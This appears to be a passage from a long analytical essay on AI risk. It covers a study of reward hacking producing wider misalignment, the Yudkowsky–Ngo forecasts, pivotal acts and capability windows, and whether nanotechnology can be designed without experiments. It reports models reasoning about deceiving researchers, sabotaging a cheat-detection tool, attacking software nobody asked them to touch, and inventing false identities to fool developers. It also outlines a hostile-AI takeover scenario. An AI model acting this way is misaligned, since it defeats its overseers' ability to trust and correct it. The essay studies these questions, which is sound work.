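An experiment by Anthropic comes closer to holding the optimiser's strength constant. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained language model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which those cheats would earn full reward.

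The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and in about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to deceive the researchers. When they had it work on the code for their own study, including a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Standard safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat but left much of the misbehaviour in place when it worked as an agent.

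The remedy that worked best was what the researchers call inoculation prompting, which meant adding a line to the training instructions that told the model cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as much, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers think a model that cheats against instructions also learns to defy its developers in general, whereas one that cheats with permission learns only to cheat. Preventing the cheating in the first place also worked, as did more varied safety training.

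This matters for the argument that strong search is dangerous in itself, because both versions of the model pursued the same reward on the same tasks with the same success, yet one was far more dangerous. The experiment also illustrates a gap in Krakovna and Kramár's result, since goals that fit the training rewards equally well caused very different amounts of trouble. Its limits are that the researchers taught the model the cheats, selected tasks that rewarded them, and did not test whether the remedy keeps working in much stronger systems. Inoculation also would not have made the cheating itself harmless. An agent that has learned to cheat on a programming test without becoming malicious might still attack another company to find out how it is being scored.

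### Scoring the 2021 forecasts

Yudkowsky told Ngo he suspected that "Stack More Layers alone", his name for enlarging networks like GPT-3, would not lead to a GPT-6 that was a true general AI. OpenAI released a GPT-6 five years later. It is debatable whether it is a true general AI, but the word "alone" has held up well, because developers also trained these models by reinforcement learning on tasks and let them compute for much longer on each problem. Yudkowsky was also right that the systems to worry about would be ones whose computation people could turn up.

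He was less accurate about where such systems would come from. He thought they were unlikely to look exactly like GPT-3 and pointed to DeepMind's more complex designs, such as MuZero. He suspected that the GPT line would not approach superintelligence before systems of another kind ended the world, though he added that he could be wrong. Whether he was right about superintelligence is still unknown, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, belongs to the GPT line.

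Ngo had argued that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuous spectrum, so that a network that memorises more and more patterns gradually comes to model the world. He admitted that this view deserved less credit because he had adopted it after the GPT models appeared, having been closer to Yudkowsky's view before then. Yudkowsky answered that one could accept the spectrum and still doubt that GPT-like designs would reach human depth. Language models have since improved step by step and taken on harder work without being replaced by a different kind of system. This favours Ngo's view, although the use of reinforcement learning means it is not a clean test.

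Ngo's other expectation, about what kind of AI people would build, has held up less well. He thought they might build AIs that understood the world much better than humans do but were much less agentic. By "agentic" he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and pursuing them over long periods. He imagined an AI scientist that was very good over hours or days but lost track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to remember. GPT-3 fitted that description. By 2026, agents were working for days, leaving notes for their successors and assigning work to one another. Ngo had said that these traits would depend on training, which may well be true, but developers chose to train for them because customers want systems that finish long jobs.

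Ngo had also thought an AI would be very unlikely to develop a model of itself by chance, without strong pressure to do so. The ExploitGym agents reasoned at length about their own transcripts, their remaining budgets and how a scorer would judge them. Training on graded tasks may have supplied that pressure, so this is stronger evidence against Ngo's optimism than against his reasoning.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed less about mathematics than Ngo supposed. Ngo expected AIs to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of research while remaining far from general, and he thought Yudkowsky denied this. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, before the world ends, but not with something designing nanomachinery. The safest approach he could describe was a shallow system that searched for machine-checkable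 proofs and never learned to think about anything else. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad together with a geometry program, was close to such a system. A year later, general language models did better, writing their proofs in ordinary prose. This supports Yudkowsky's comparison of AI with a driver of red cars who turns out to be able to drive blue ones too. Mathematical skill could be developed separately, but general systems were more useful and developers built them.

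Ngo had also guessed that training on large amounts of data that reward obedience would by default give an AI a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. He noted that people still do many things that go against that instinct. His description fits an agent that calls an attack unethical and then joins it. Yudkowsky had predicted that hard optimisation would produce things that merely correlate with the intended goal in training, and a fixation on the scorer is a good example. Both forecasts look reasonable, and they differ mainly in how reassuring they take a constraint that usually holds to be.

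Ngo placed most of the danger in agents trained to achieve long-term goals in rich, open-ended environments, and thought they were a long way from causing disaster. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents working on bounded tasks, though many of them ran for several days. Whether the attack counts against his view depends on how OpenAI had trained its research model, which is among the details OpenAI withheld.

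Shah's view that the danger grows gradually implied that developers would see mild versions of the problem first, and they have now seen several. The shift that Soares expected is still untested because no system has yet destroyed or saved the world.

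## Is there a level that is useful and still safe?

A capability window exists for a task if a system can be good enough to do it while staying below the danger level. One exists for predicting the shape of a protein, because AlphaFold does that and couldn't take over anything. It is much less clear whether one exists for a pivotal act. People who expect AI to become lethal soon care most about this case, because a safe system helps only briefly if everyone else remains free to build an unsafe one.

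### Pivotal acts

In September 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that, in the best case he expected, only a few groups would have general AI for somewhere between three months and two years, and they could choose not to push it to the point where it destroys the world. After that, too many others would have it. The early groups would have to use that time to stop the rest, and Yudkowsky thought this would require doing something people can't do without AI, since otherwise they could do it now.

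Yudkowsky's example was to build self-copying molecular machines that work in the open air and use them only to melt all GPUs, the processors that train and run most large AI models. Ngo and Yudkowsky recorded that this was never his plan. The machines would be needlessly hard to align because they would have to cope with the outside world in all its detail. He had an easier act in mind but wouldn't name it, because it was also far outside what is politically acceptable. He used the GPU example to indicate how much power an act would need, and in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he calls it a mild overestimate of that power.

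Because Yudkowsky keeps the real act to himself, nobody else can check how mild the overestimate is. This matters because an AI below the danger level might be able to perform an act that needed much less capability, even if that level were low. One gentler suggestion is to have AI build fast software copies of human brains, so that thousands of copies of good thinkers could watch for dangerous projects and intervene. This would destroy less property, but nobody has shown that a weaker AI could do it.

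### The argument that the window is closed

*AGI Ruin* claims that no weak system can perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky writes that a sponge is safe, but building one doesn't prevent a rival company from destroying the world six months later. The people who would have to be stopped don't want to be, and they are about as capable as those who would stop them. A system that could break this deadlock would do things its users could not have worked out, so Yudkowsky concludes that it can't be safe merely because it is weak.

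This leaves out quantity. A system could achieve what people can't because it is fast, cheap and easy to copy, even if none of its thoughts were beyond a good researcher. Yudkowsky's answer to proposals of this kind is to ask why nobody is already doing the work with people. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Shah mentioned AI help with literature reviews, among other things. Yudkowsky replied that if this were enough to save the world, someone should be spending at least $50 million on human literature reviews right now. That test is fair for literature reviews, but less fair for work that would need 100,000 excellent researchers, because there aren't that many to hire.

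Yudkowsky also argued that useful and dangerous abilities come together. He told Ngo that it is very hard to build a system that can drive red cars but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones. Developers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the basic ability. He pointed out that the human brain has a region for vision but none for designing cars, yet people can design them. On this view, an AI that has learned to do very hard engineering already has most of what it needs to outwit its operators.

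Yudkowsky allowed that AI at the level of his "village idiot" could be safe, and worried more about AI at Einstein's level. In a later conversation with Ngo, he said the interval between the two looked a little wider to him than it used to, because DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone. A wider interval leaves more room for AI that is useful and still safe. But he expected that period not to last long, and guessed that there would be less than five years of roughly human-level AI before someone could destroy the world by making such a system more powerful.

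Training makes the problem worse, according to *AGI Ruin*. Developers can let a system fail at chess a million times, but they can't let it fail a thousand times at melting the world's GPUs, because people would notice. To succeed, the system would have to apply its skills far outside the situations it had trained on. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a reactor core, which is safe only as long as its design keeps it from melting down. He wrote that he would still accept a system that performed a pivotal feat with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

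Shah used the same car comparison to argue that, if driving skill carries over from red cars to blue ones, good behaviour that an AI learns on safe tasks might carry over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky agreed that things can generalise, but he expected the AI's skill to carry over and its willingness to accept correction not to. His reason was the one Soares gave with his laser example: a plan that can get past obstacles tends to get past correction too. Shah saw no particular reason to expect success, but no overwhelming reason to expect failure.

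### STEM-level AI

Bensinger tried to name the relevant level. His *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* defines a "STEM-level" AI as one with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people do. Such a system might know no physics, like a clever person who never studied it. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Unless there are breakthroughs in alignment, STEM-level systems that understand their situation and don't value human survival will want to kill everyone if they can.
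2. Unless there are such breakthroughs, they won't value human survival.
3. Unless there are breakthroughs in alignment or in global coordination, developers will scale early STEM-level systems until they understand their situation and are able to kill everyone.
4. Those breakthroughs very probably won't come in time.

By "early" Bensinger means within five years of a developer correctly seeing that it could build such a system within a year. So STEM level isn't quite the danger level. The third premise is about what developers do next, and it allows for a system that reasons like a scientist but can't yet overpower anyone. Bensinger claims that developers won't stay at that level for long.

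He also explains why a system in that range would be hard to keep safe. Frontier science requires a mind to spend most of its effort on the tiny share of questions that bear on the problem. He thinks a system this strategic about its own thoughts will be much harder to keep from being strategic about the world. A chess program is a partial counterexample, since it is highly selective about which lines to examine but not strategic about anything outside the game. However, it has no model of the world to be strategic about, and a scientist needs one.

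Bensinger considers two ways to restrain such a system. Developers could train it to stop whenever its thinking approached a dangerous topic, but real problems mix topics and nobody can list the dangerous ones. They could also limit how hard it tries, but that may make it useless, and it may still build another system that tries harder.

### A toy example

The dispute depends a great deal on how closely useful and dangerous skills rise together. As an invented example, suppose a task needs an engineering skill of 10, and the operators can withstand a manipulation skill of up to 8. Let the link be the number of points of manipulation skill that come with each point of engineering skill.

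| Link | Manipulation skill when engineering reaches 10 | Engineering skill at which operators lose control | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 16 | open, from 10 to 16 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 11.4 | open, from 10 to 11.4 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10 | vanishes |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8.9 | closed |

If every value of the link between 0.5 and 0.9 is equally likely, the window has a 75% chance of being open. If the link is 0.9, the operators could reopen the window in either of two ways. They could raise their own limit from 8 to 9.5, perhaps by giving the system fewer ways to act, or they could find a version of the task that needs an engineering skill of only 8.

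The link between engineering skill and manipulation skill may not be constant. Yudkowsky told Ngo to expect some strange thresholds in the history of AI, as there had been in human history when culture took off. Suppose the link is 0.5, but once engineering skill passes 9, the system starts to model the people around it and gains 4 extra points of manipulation skill. At 10 it has 5 + 4 = 9 points, which is too many. Tests up to 9 would have shown at most 4.5 points, which would have looked comfortably safe. Ngo answered that AI's effects should have few thresholds, because people will do whatever the AI can't. This is a good argument about the economy, but it applies less to a system's ability to deceive the people who use it.

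### Reasons to expect a loose link

Ngo argued that evolution shaped human brains very little for science and a great deal for seeking power, so it should be much easier to build a machine that matches Einstein at science than one that matches him at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but he thought people who didn't know what the two abilities have in common would overestimate how far one could go without the other. Ngo saw the opposite bias too, since people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky accepted this and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be much more inclined to assume that any being that can hear can also see.

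In his written case, Ngo compared a question-answering AI to a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees have reasonably general intelligence, but it evolved for surviving in forests, so they find science very hard to learn. Ngo argued that a human-level AI trained only to answer questions should find it similarly hard to learn to influence the world. Beth Barnes, another participant, objected that predicting the world and influencing it seem much more alike than living among chimpanzees and doing science. She seems to be right where people are concerned, because a system that can predict how a reader will respond to each of 1,000 messages can influence that reader by choosing among them.

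Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed whether an AI would lack skills that its training didn't reward, such as long-term memory. Yudkowsky mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a factor of ten. Yudkowsky said that, having seen a factor of ten, he wouldn't be surprised by a factor of a hundred. Keeping a skill out of training may therefore weaken it without removing it.

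Yudkowsky came closest to accepting that a useful and safe level might exist when he discussed shallow thinking. He thought that science takes some very shallow steps, many medium ones and an occasional very deep one, and that a system capable of the deep ones would also notice that the world contains people. But he said he could not absolutely rule out a system that did science skilfully by having 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. Such a system would surprise him about as much as a correct guess in 2014 that Go would need less real thought than driving.

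Shah described more modest helpers. One AI would inspect a neural network and give its parts names that people can understand. Another would rewrite the network as readable computer code, and a third would search for inputs that make it misbehave, so that developers could train on them. He thought such systems could know a lot about how networks relate to human concepts without being very general. Yudkowsky had considered similar ideas, and he objected that these helpers would not be enough, rather than that they were dangerous. He said better tools for reading a network would give developers stronger evidence that it was planning to kill them, but no way to stop it.

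Yudkowsky and Shah also disagreed about how much a system modest enough to be safe would help. Yudkowsky suspected that "AI that helps with alignment" stays attractive because people imagine a system that provides complete recipes for molecular machines when asked how powerful it is, but one that gives a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. Shah agreed that it was useful to separate the two kinds of system and said he meant the modest kind. He still thought it would reduce the risk significantly, because he expected alignment to be much easier than Yudkowsky did.

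Christiano took a similar position in his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, arguing that AI can help with safety research well before it could take over. In the toy example, the first useful contributions might need a skill of 5 or 6, and they could raise the level of skill that operators can withstand before anyone builds a system at 10. In Shah's story of gradual success, systems help to regulate AI or solve alignment before they start to search for ways to seize control. This story requires even less, only that some range of capability is useful and still safe, and developers could pass through that range without knowing it was there.

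### The alignment textbook

In a forum debate about *AGI Ruin*, one participant imagined a language model that writes the alignment textbook ten mathematicians as good as Terence Tao would produce in 20 years, which experts would then check. He argued that people evolved to resist deception but not to do mathematics, so an AI that improved evenly at everything would surpass them at mathematics long before it could fool them. The operators could also erase its memory, ask for several more textbooks and compare the proofs. To fool the operators, the copies would have to plant the same flaw in each textbook without communicating.

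Others replied that alignment is a bad subject for this plan because its problems are about agents and deception, so a system that could solve them would have to understand both. One critic added that the design in the textbook would need to be secure against attack, and he couldn't see how an AI could be superhuman at thinking about security without also being superhuman at deception. The proposer answered that some excellent security researchers are poor at reading people. Another participant doubted that people resist manipulation well, given how many fall for crude attempts every day.

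The critics are more convincing about alignment as a subject. In the toy example, the link is probably stronger for alignment than for turbine design, because the useful knowledge and the dangerous knowledge overlap. Yudkowsky had made a similar point when Ngo proposed faster alignment research as a pivotal act. He called engineering nanosystems less dangerous, because solving alignment seemed to require an AI that writes AI code and models human psychology in great detail. Comparing several textbooks would help catch random errors and clumsy deceptions, but copies of one model reason alike and might independently insert the same flaw.

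The proposer is more convincing about what deception would take. A system that understands deception could still fail to deceive a particular team of experts on its first attempt, with no memory and no knowledge of what the other copies wrote. These restrictions raise the level of capability that the operators can withstand. Whether they raise it enough depends mostly on whether experts can check such a book at all, which is a separate problem.

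### What recent models suggest

AlphaFold and AlphaZero improved at their tasks without gaining any ability to manipulate people. If narrow systems like these could do everything a pivotal act requires, a wide range of capability levels would be both useful and safe. But Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo that AlphaFold does only a small part of the work needed to invent nanotechnology, because it can't come up with new concepts.

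For general models, how closely usefulness and danger are linked seems to depend on the kind of work. In software, the useful skill and the dangerous one are nearly the same, because someone who can find the flaws in a network can repair or exploit them. GPT-6 Astra broke into a well-defended test network when AISI told it to, and in other simulations it attacked software that nobody had asked it to touch. It also invented false identities to deceive simulated developers, but this is weak evidence about its ability to manipulate people, because it doesn't show how well the trick would work on real people who were watching for it.

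These models' abilities are also uneven. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could work for days and organise one another, yet they misunderstood how their own test was scored and missed the easiest way to pass. This unevenness is evidence against the idea that all abilities rise together, but it doesn't guarantee that the dangerous ones will lag. They could even rise faster than the useful ones, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human persuasion and have seen far less about how to build a molecular machine. Researchers could test this by scoring successive general models on hard engineering and on manipulation, and checking whether the two scores rise at the same rate.

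Ngo asked where AI without much general intelligence would reach its limits in science, and Yudkowsky suspected that it would be below the level of a village idiot. Language models now write proofs at the standard of an Olympiad gold medal. This isn't conclusive, because he thought mathematics was shallower than science. Still, either systems without much general intelligence can go further than he thought, which is evidence for a level that is useful and still safe, or today's models have a good deal of general intelligence and the world is already some way into his five years.

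### Does it have to be one act?

Ngo complained that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". Counting only one enormous feat means ignoring every safe, modest use of AI. Christiano also rejected the need for a single decisive act, because many smaller contributions could together reduce the risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% a year and never changes. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years is then about 88%. If research, regulation and better defences instead halve the yearly risk each year, the total chance never exceeds about 19%, even though no single improvement is decisive. But the improvements have to keep pace with the danger, which Yudkowsky expects to grow as hardware and algorithms improve. *AGI Ruin* says that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If that is right,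 small improvements won't come fast enough.

Governments might also act without any help from AI. Ngo listed three measures and guessed at the effort each would need, calling the guesses wild speculations:

- The United States and China could keep any other country from becoming a leader in AI with about the effort that went into banning chemical and biological weapons.
- They could enforce a ban on AIs above a certain level of autonomy with about the effort that goes into fighting climate change.
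- They could start a sincere joint project to build general AI with about the effort of the Apollo programme.

Yudkowsky called the first estimate wholly false. Because AI is easier and more profitable to build than those weapons, he thought that stopping other countries would require credible threats of military action against former allies, and effort on the scale of the First World War. He said that effort on the scale of the Second World War would begin to buy significant time, but he didn't expect governments to come close to that. Soares concluded that Ngo and Yudkowsky differed on two big points. One was this question of how easily politics or unfrightening AI could end the dangerous period, and the other was whether deep, general thinking quickly turns a harmless system into a frightening one.

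Even if some range of capability is both useful and safe, it protects only those who stay within it. Yudkowsky compared narrow AI to nuclear power plants, which produce more wealth as people build more of them. He said general AI is more like a plant with a dial that yields more wealth as its owners turn it up, until at some unmarked point the atmosphere ignites.

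## Could enough computation design nanotechnology without experiments?

Yudkowsky's usual example of engineering that people can't do is molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines built to atomic precision, some of which could copy themselves. *AGI Ruin* sketches how a hostile AI might get it. The AI e-mails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins assemble themselves into a tiny factory, and the factory builds stronger machines.

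The AI in this sketch does no laboratory research. It works out every step beforehand, and the first batch works. If that is possible, a system that thinks well enough and has an internet connection could already be above the danger level. Otherwise, the danger level also depends on which laboratories the system can use.

### What Drexler proposed

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. In 1981 Drexler proposed using machines to hold molecules in exact positions so that they reacted only at chosen sites, according to Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) worked out the engineering of factories that would fit on a desk. Conveyors and positioning devices would join small parts into larger ones, up to products of everyday size, including more factories. Drexler calculated that the devices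 could carry out about a million reactions a second and fail about as rarely as the switches in a computer.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. Smalley had argued that a machine placing atoms one at a time would need many "fingers" around each reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler answered that he had never proposed handling single atoms. He said his machines would position whole molecules, which need no fingers because their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours.

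Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually not the one you want. Controlling the reaction requires something like an enzyme, a protein that surrounds the reacting molecules and guides them. Enzymes need water, he wrote, and nothing that works in water can make a silicon crystal or steel. He had seen no convincing argument that Drexler's method would work reliably for more than a very short list of reactions.

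Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that nobody had proposed. Smalley also overstated the need for water, because some enzymes work in other liquids and industry grows silicon crystals without any enzymes. But Smalley's question about the list was a good one, and Drexler answered it with calculations rather than a list of reactions that someone had carried out. According to The New Atlantis (2004), nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler. That is some evidence that his machines break no law of physics, but an engineer can't learn from it which reactions to use.

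The US National Academies report *Molecular Self-Assembly* (National Research Council, 2006) accepts that Drexler's arguments use established science, but concludes that nobody could reliably predict which reactions his proposed factories could perform, how fast they would run or how often they would make mistakes. The committee found feasibility hard to judge because so few of the key ideas had been demonstrated experimentally, and it pointed out that showing a structure to be stable doesn't tell anyone how to build it. It recommended funding experiments. Drexler's supporters largely agreed, and the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* called the result "quite good".

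The committee's point about mistakes also applies to Yudkowsky's beaker. Parts that assemble themselves have no way to correct errors, so the risk of failure grows with the number of parts. If each join fails once in 10,000 times, a machine with 100 joins is built correctly 99% of the time, but one with 100,000 joins is built correctly about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and factories avoid this problem by removing bad parts at each stage, and a designer would have to include a way to do that too.

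### Diamond and protein

People use "nanotechnology" for two kinds of machine made of very different materials. Drexler's later machines are stiff, dry frameworks, typically of carbon atoms arranged as in diamond. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group formed to develop them, described a desktop device, which nobody has built, that would take in natural gas or propane and make diamond-like products.

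Proteins fold in water and are floppy and fairly weak, but every cell makes them, companies sell them by post, and some already assemble into machines. The National Research Council's example is the bacterial ribosome, which builds proteins. Its roughly 55 proteins and several RNA molecules will assemble themselves in a test tube.

A team at the University of Nottingham tried to test whether a fine probe could build on a diamond surface, but gave up after ten months, largely because the surface is so hard to image. Simulations of the probe had taken years and had not revealed this problem. The team moved to silicon, which is easier to work with, and made a tiny mechanical switch.

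Even the best design would face some obstacles. The forum post *grey goo is unlikely* notes that large temperature differences can't last across very small distances, so a microscopic machine can't melt material in one spot as a 3D printer does. A self-copying machine made of a scarce material would also run short of it, as algae often run short of iron.

Yudkowsky's route to nanotechnology starts with proteins, for which designers have an enormous amount of laboratory data, and ends with diamond-like machines, for which they have almost none.

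### Why chemistry is hard to compute

In principle a designer needs no data, because physicists know the equation that governs electrons in molecules. The trouble is solving it. An orbital is a region that can hold one electron of each spin, up and down. Suppose a molecule has 20 electrons, ten of each spin, and 20 orbitals for them. An exact calculation within those orbitals has to consider every way of placing them:

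ways to place ten electrons in 20 orbitals = 184,756

configurations for both spins = 184,756² ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁰

Storing one number for each configuration takes about 270 gigabytes, which a large computer can handle. With 50 electrons in 50 orbitals there are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ configurations, and storing a number for each would take millions of times all the storage on Earth. Each extra electron and orbital multiplies the total by nearly four, so a thousand times more computation makes room for about five more of each. A googol steps, the guess quoted earlier for what this universe might supply, would be enough to visit each configuration once for only about 170 electrons in 170 orbitals. A molecule of table sugar has 182 electrons, and a small protein has about 6,000.

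Chemists therefore approximate. The most popular method, density functional theory, uses the overall density of electrons instead of tracking every arrangement. Its computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of electrons, so if a calculation took a minute for 100 electrons, it would take about 150 days for the small protein. The time for a more accurate standard method grows with the seventh power. If that method also took a minute for 100 electrons, the protein would take about five million years. Faster versions ignore the weak influence of distant electrons, which adds some further error.

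The errors can matter a great deal. The simplest form of density functional theory predicts that germanium, the material of the first transistors, conducts electricity like a metal. Reactions are even more sensitive, because their speed depends exponentially on the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross:

speed ∝ e^(−barrier / 0.6)

The barrier is in kilocalories per mole, and 0.6 is the value at room temperature. If a design relies on the intended reaction having a calculated barrier 3 kilocalories per mole lower than that of an unwanted reaction, the right product should outnumber the wrong one by about 150 to 1. But if the calculation overestimates that difference by 3 kilocalories per mole, which is quite possible with common methods, the two products form in equal amounts and the machine jams.

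Simulations of the kind of chemistry Drexler proposed have given conflicting results. In 2004 David Mann and colleagues simulated a diamond-like tool meant to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The better of their two versions failed in four runs out of five because the tool pulled the atoms off again. In a later simulation using a different method, the tool succeeded every time. Only an experiment or a much better calculation could settle which result was right.

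An unlimited computer would remove this barrier. It could solve the equation for any finite number of atoms, to any desired accuracy. It could do so for each of the 10¹³⁰ possible proteins that are 100 amino acids long, and keep the best. No foreseeable computer comes anywhere near this, so a person who reasons as if an AI could "just simulate" its designs is implicitly assuming unlimited computation.

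Designers can still avoid the hardest calculations, because they only need to predict the molecules in their design and can choose ones that are predictable. A commenter in the debate described below compared this to electronics, where engineers study a transistor in detail once and then treat it as a simple part. Better approximations may also arrive, some of them from AI. But another commenter saw a vicious circle in which an AI may need vast computing power to invent nanotechnology, and nanotechnology to build vast computing power.

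### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known argument that a strong enough mind needs very little data is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where one person in a thousand is as intelligent as Einstein, stars begin to brighten and dim, one per second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. The stars stop after a month and a half, when people have received 4,194,304 bits that form a kind of picture. A second picture arrives ten years later. By the time a third arrives, physicists have worked out much of the physics of the world that is sending them.

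The senders turn out to be rather stupid, and they run humanity's universe on a computer. People persuade the senders to give them internet access, then solve the senders' version of protein folding and send orders to the senders' laboratories. An unsuspecting helper mixes some vials, and the contents grow into nanomachines. The whole episode takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people inside the computer.

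Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used his evidence extremely inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepted that evidence limits what can be inferred, since one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but he thought this limit was far above anything people achieve. The arithmetic supports his claim about the limit, because a small webcam frame holds about seven million bits, far more than anyone needs to write down the laws of physics.

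He also stated the condition his critics rely on, which is that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The computational physicist who writes as titotal asked what the pixels in the apple video correlate with. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds that moves each of them about a nanometre, roughly a millionth of the width of one pixel. (titotal's own figure is some ten times smaller because the essay doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass.) A breeze moves them far more. The video shows two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which on its face counts against the idea that masses attract.

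Henry Cavendish measured that attraction in 1798, with a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. titotal concluded that deductions need suitable observations, which rarely come about by accident. At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass, from which readers had tried to imagine deducing gravity, came from computer graphics software that contained no law of gravity.

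The two writers were partly discussing different claims. Yudkowsky said that the superintelligence would think of general relativity, perhaps not as its leading hypothesis, while titotal mostly showed that it couldn't establish even Newton's theory. A mind that had thought of the right theory but couldn't distinguish it from a hundred others would save a great deal of time by knowing what to look for, but it still couldn't safely build anything that depended on which theory was right.

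The laws of physics relevant to nanotechnology aren't in doubt, and an AI could look them up, but it would lack facts about the particular materials and conditions. A bottle labelled 99.9% pure contains one foreign molecule in a thousand, and the label may not identify it. Nobody has recorded how warm the helper's room is or how long he will stir. Many properties of diamond-like parts are unknown because no such parts exist. With unlimited computation, the AI could work out what would happen for each possible impurity, but not which impurity was in the bottle.

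Chaos also limits what computation can predict. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) question the common assumption that a mind with unlimited computing power could do practically anything. In a liquid, a tiny error in the position of one molecule grows so fast that the calculated paths of the molecules are wrong in well under a billionth of a second. This is less of a problem for chemistry than it sounds, because a chemist needs average rates rather than the path of any single molecule. Chaos is a bigger problem for a plan that depends on the weather or on one person's mood.

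A designer can make some missing facts irrelevant. Engineers do this when they build bridges stronger than they expect to need, and an unlimited computer could search for the design that works under the widest range of conditions. Suppose success depends on ten unknown facts, each with two equally likely answers. A designer who has to guess them all has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. If a robust design makes eight of them irrelevant, the chance rises to one in four, and sending out several versions raises it further. Success without experiments therefore depends on how many facts no design can work around. There may be few for proteins, but the number for diamond-like machines is unknown because nobody has done the experiments that would show which facts matter.

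### Is it a one-shot process?

The forum post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* applies this reasoning to Yudkowsky's sketch. It argues that an engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time only because other people have already tested every chip on it, and that nanomachines have no such parts. According to the post, simulation can't replace the tests because large systems are too hard to simulate from the basic laws of physics. An AI also couldn't easily hide the tests inside innocent research, since the facts it needs are specific to nanomachines and other experiments wouldn't supply them.

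Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the same style of thinking would have concluded in 2008 that no superintelligence could solve protein folding, as people had told him at the time. He had considered this the hardest step towards nanotechnology, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could do it for special proteins chosen for their predictability. AlphaFold, which is not a superintelligence, then did it for natural proteins in general. Given this, he thought it would be strange to insist that a superintelligence couldn't find a few predictable proteins to start from.

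His reply is strong against anyone who argues from the size of the exact calculation. AlphaFold found regularities that make it unnecessary to solve the equation for 6,000 electrons, and there may be others like them. The proteins that designers invent from scratch are also often more stable and regular than natural ones, which confirms his guess about special cases.

The reply is much weaker against the claim that design needs experiments. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures, which laboratories had measured one by one and deposited in a public archive since 1971. It also used the genetic sequences of a huge number of living things, which in effect record the results of evolution's trial and error. AlphaFold could not have been built without those measurements. A commenter added that its predictions are still uncertain for some regions of proteins, and that small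 errors multiply in a plan that allows only one attempt. No comparable archive exists for diamond-like machines. A developer could train a network on calculated structures instead, but the network would also learn the errors in the calculations.

Another commenter, who leaned towards Yudkowsky, thought that people depend on experiments largely because they make so many mistakes in reasoning, and that a mind that made fewer could combine thousands of weak clues from published papers and test its ideas against results already online. The same commenter quoted Drexler's *Radical Abundance*, which points out that engineers built good bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. Even now, Drexler adds, nobody calculates the strength of a particular steel. Engineers look it up in a table or pull a sample in a machine until it breaks. Incomplete knowledge is therefore often enough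 for a design, but someone still has to have measured the materials.

Even the people in Yudkowsky's story used experimental results. They read the senders' physics papers before they built anything, and they learned more from the senders' experiments than the senders had.

### Proteins by design

AI can now design new proteins, and the share that work roughly indicates how close researchers are to getting a design right the first time. In 2023 Joseph Watson and colleagues reported that 19% of the proteins they designed to stick to a chosen target did so in the laboratory. Using a program called BindCraft, Martin Pacesa and colleagues (2025) averaged 46% across 12 targets, with rates for individual targets ranging from 10% to 100%. Antibodies are harder to design: Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that 16% of its antibody designs worked, and that it found at least one working design for half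 of its 52 targets by testing no more than 20 designs for each.

Binding to a target is a much simpler task for a protein than speeding up a reaction. In 2025 Donghyo Kim and colleagues tested a first batch of 96 designs for enzymes that use zinc to break a chemical bond. The best design was far better than earlier designed enzymes of its type, but the team needed laboratory tests to identify it.

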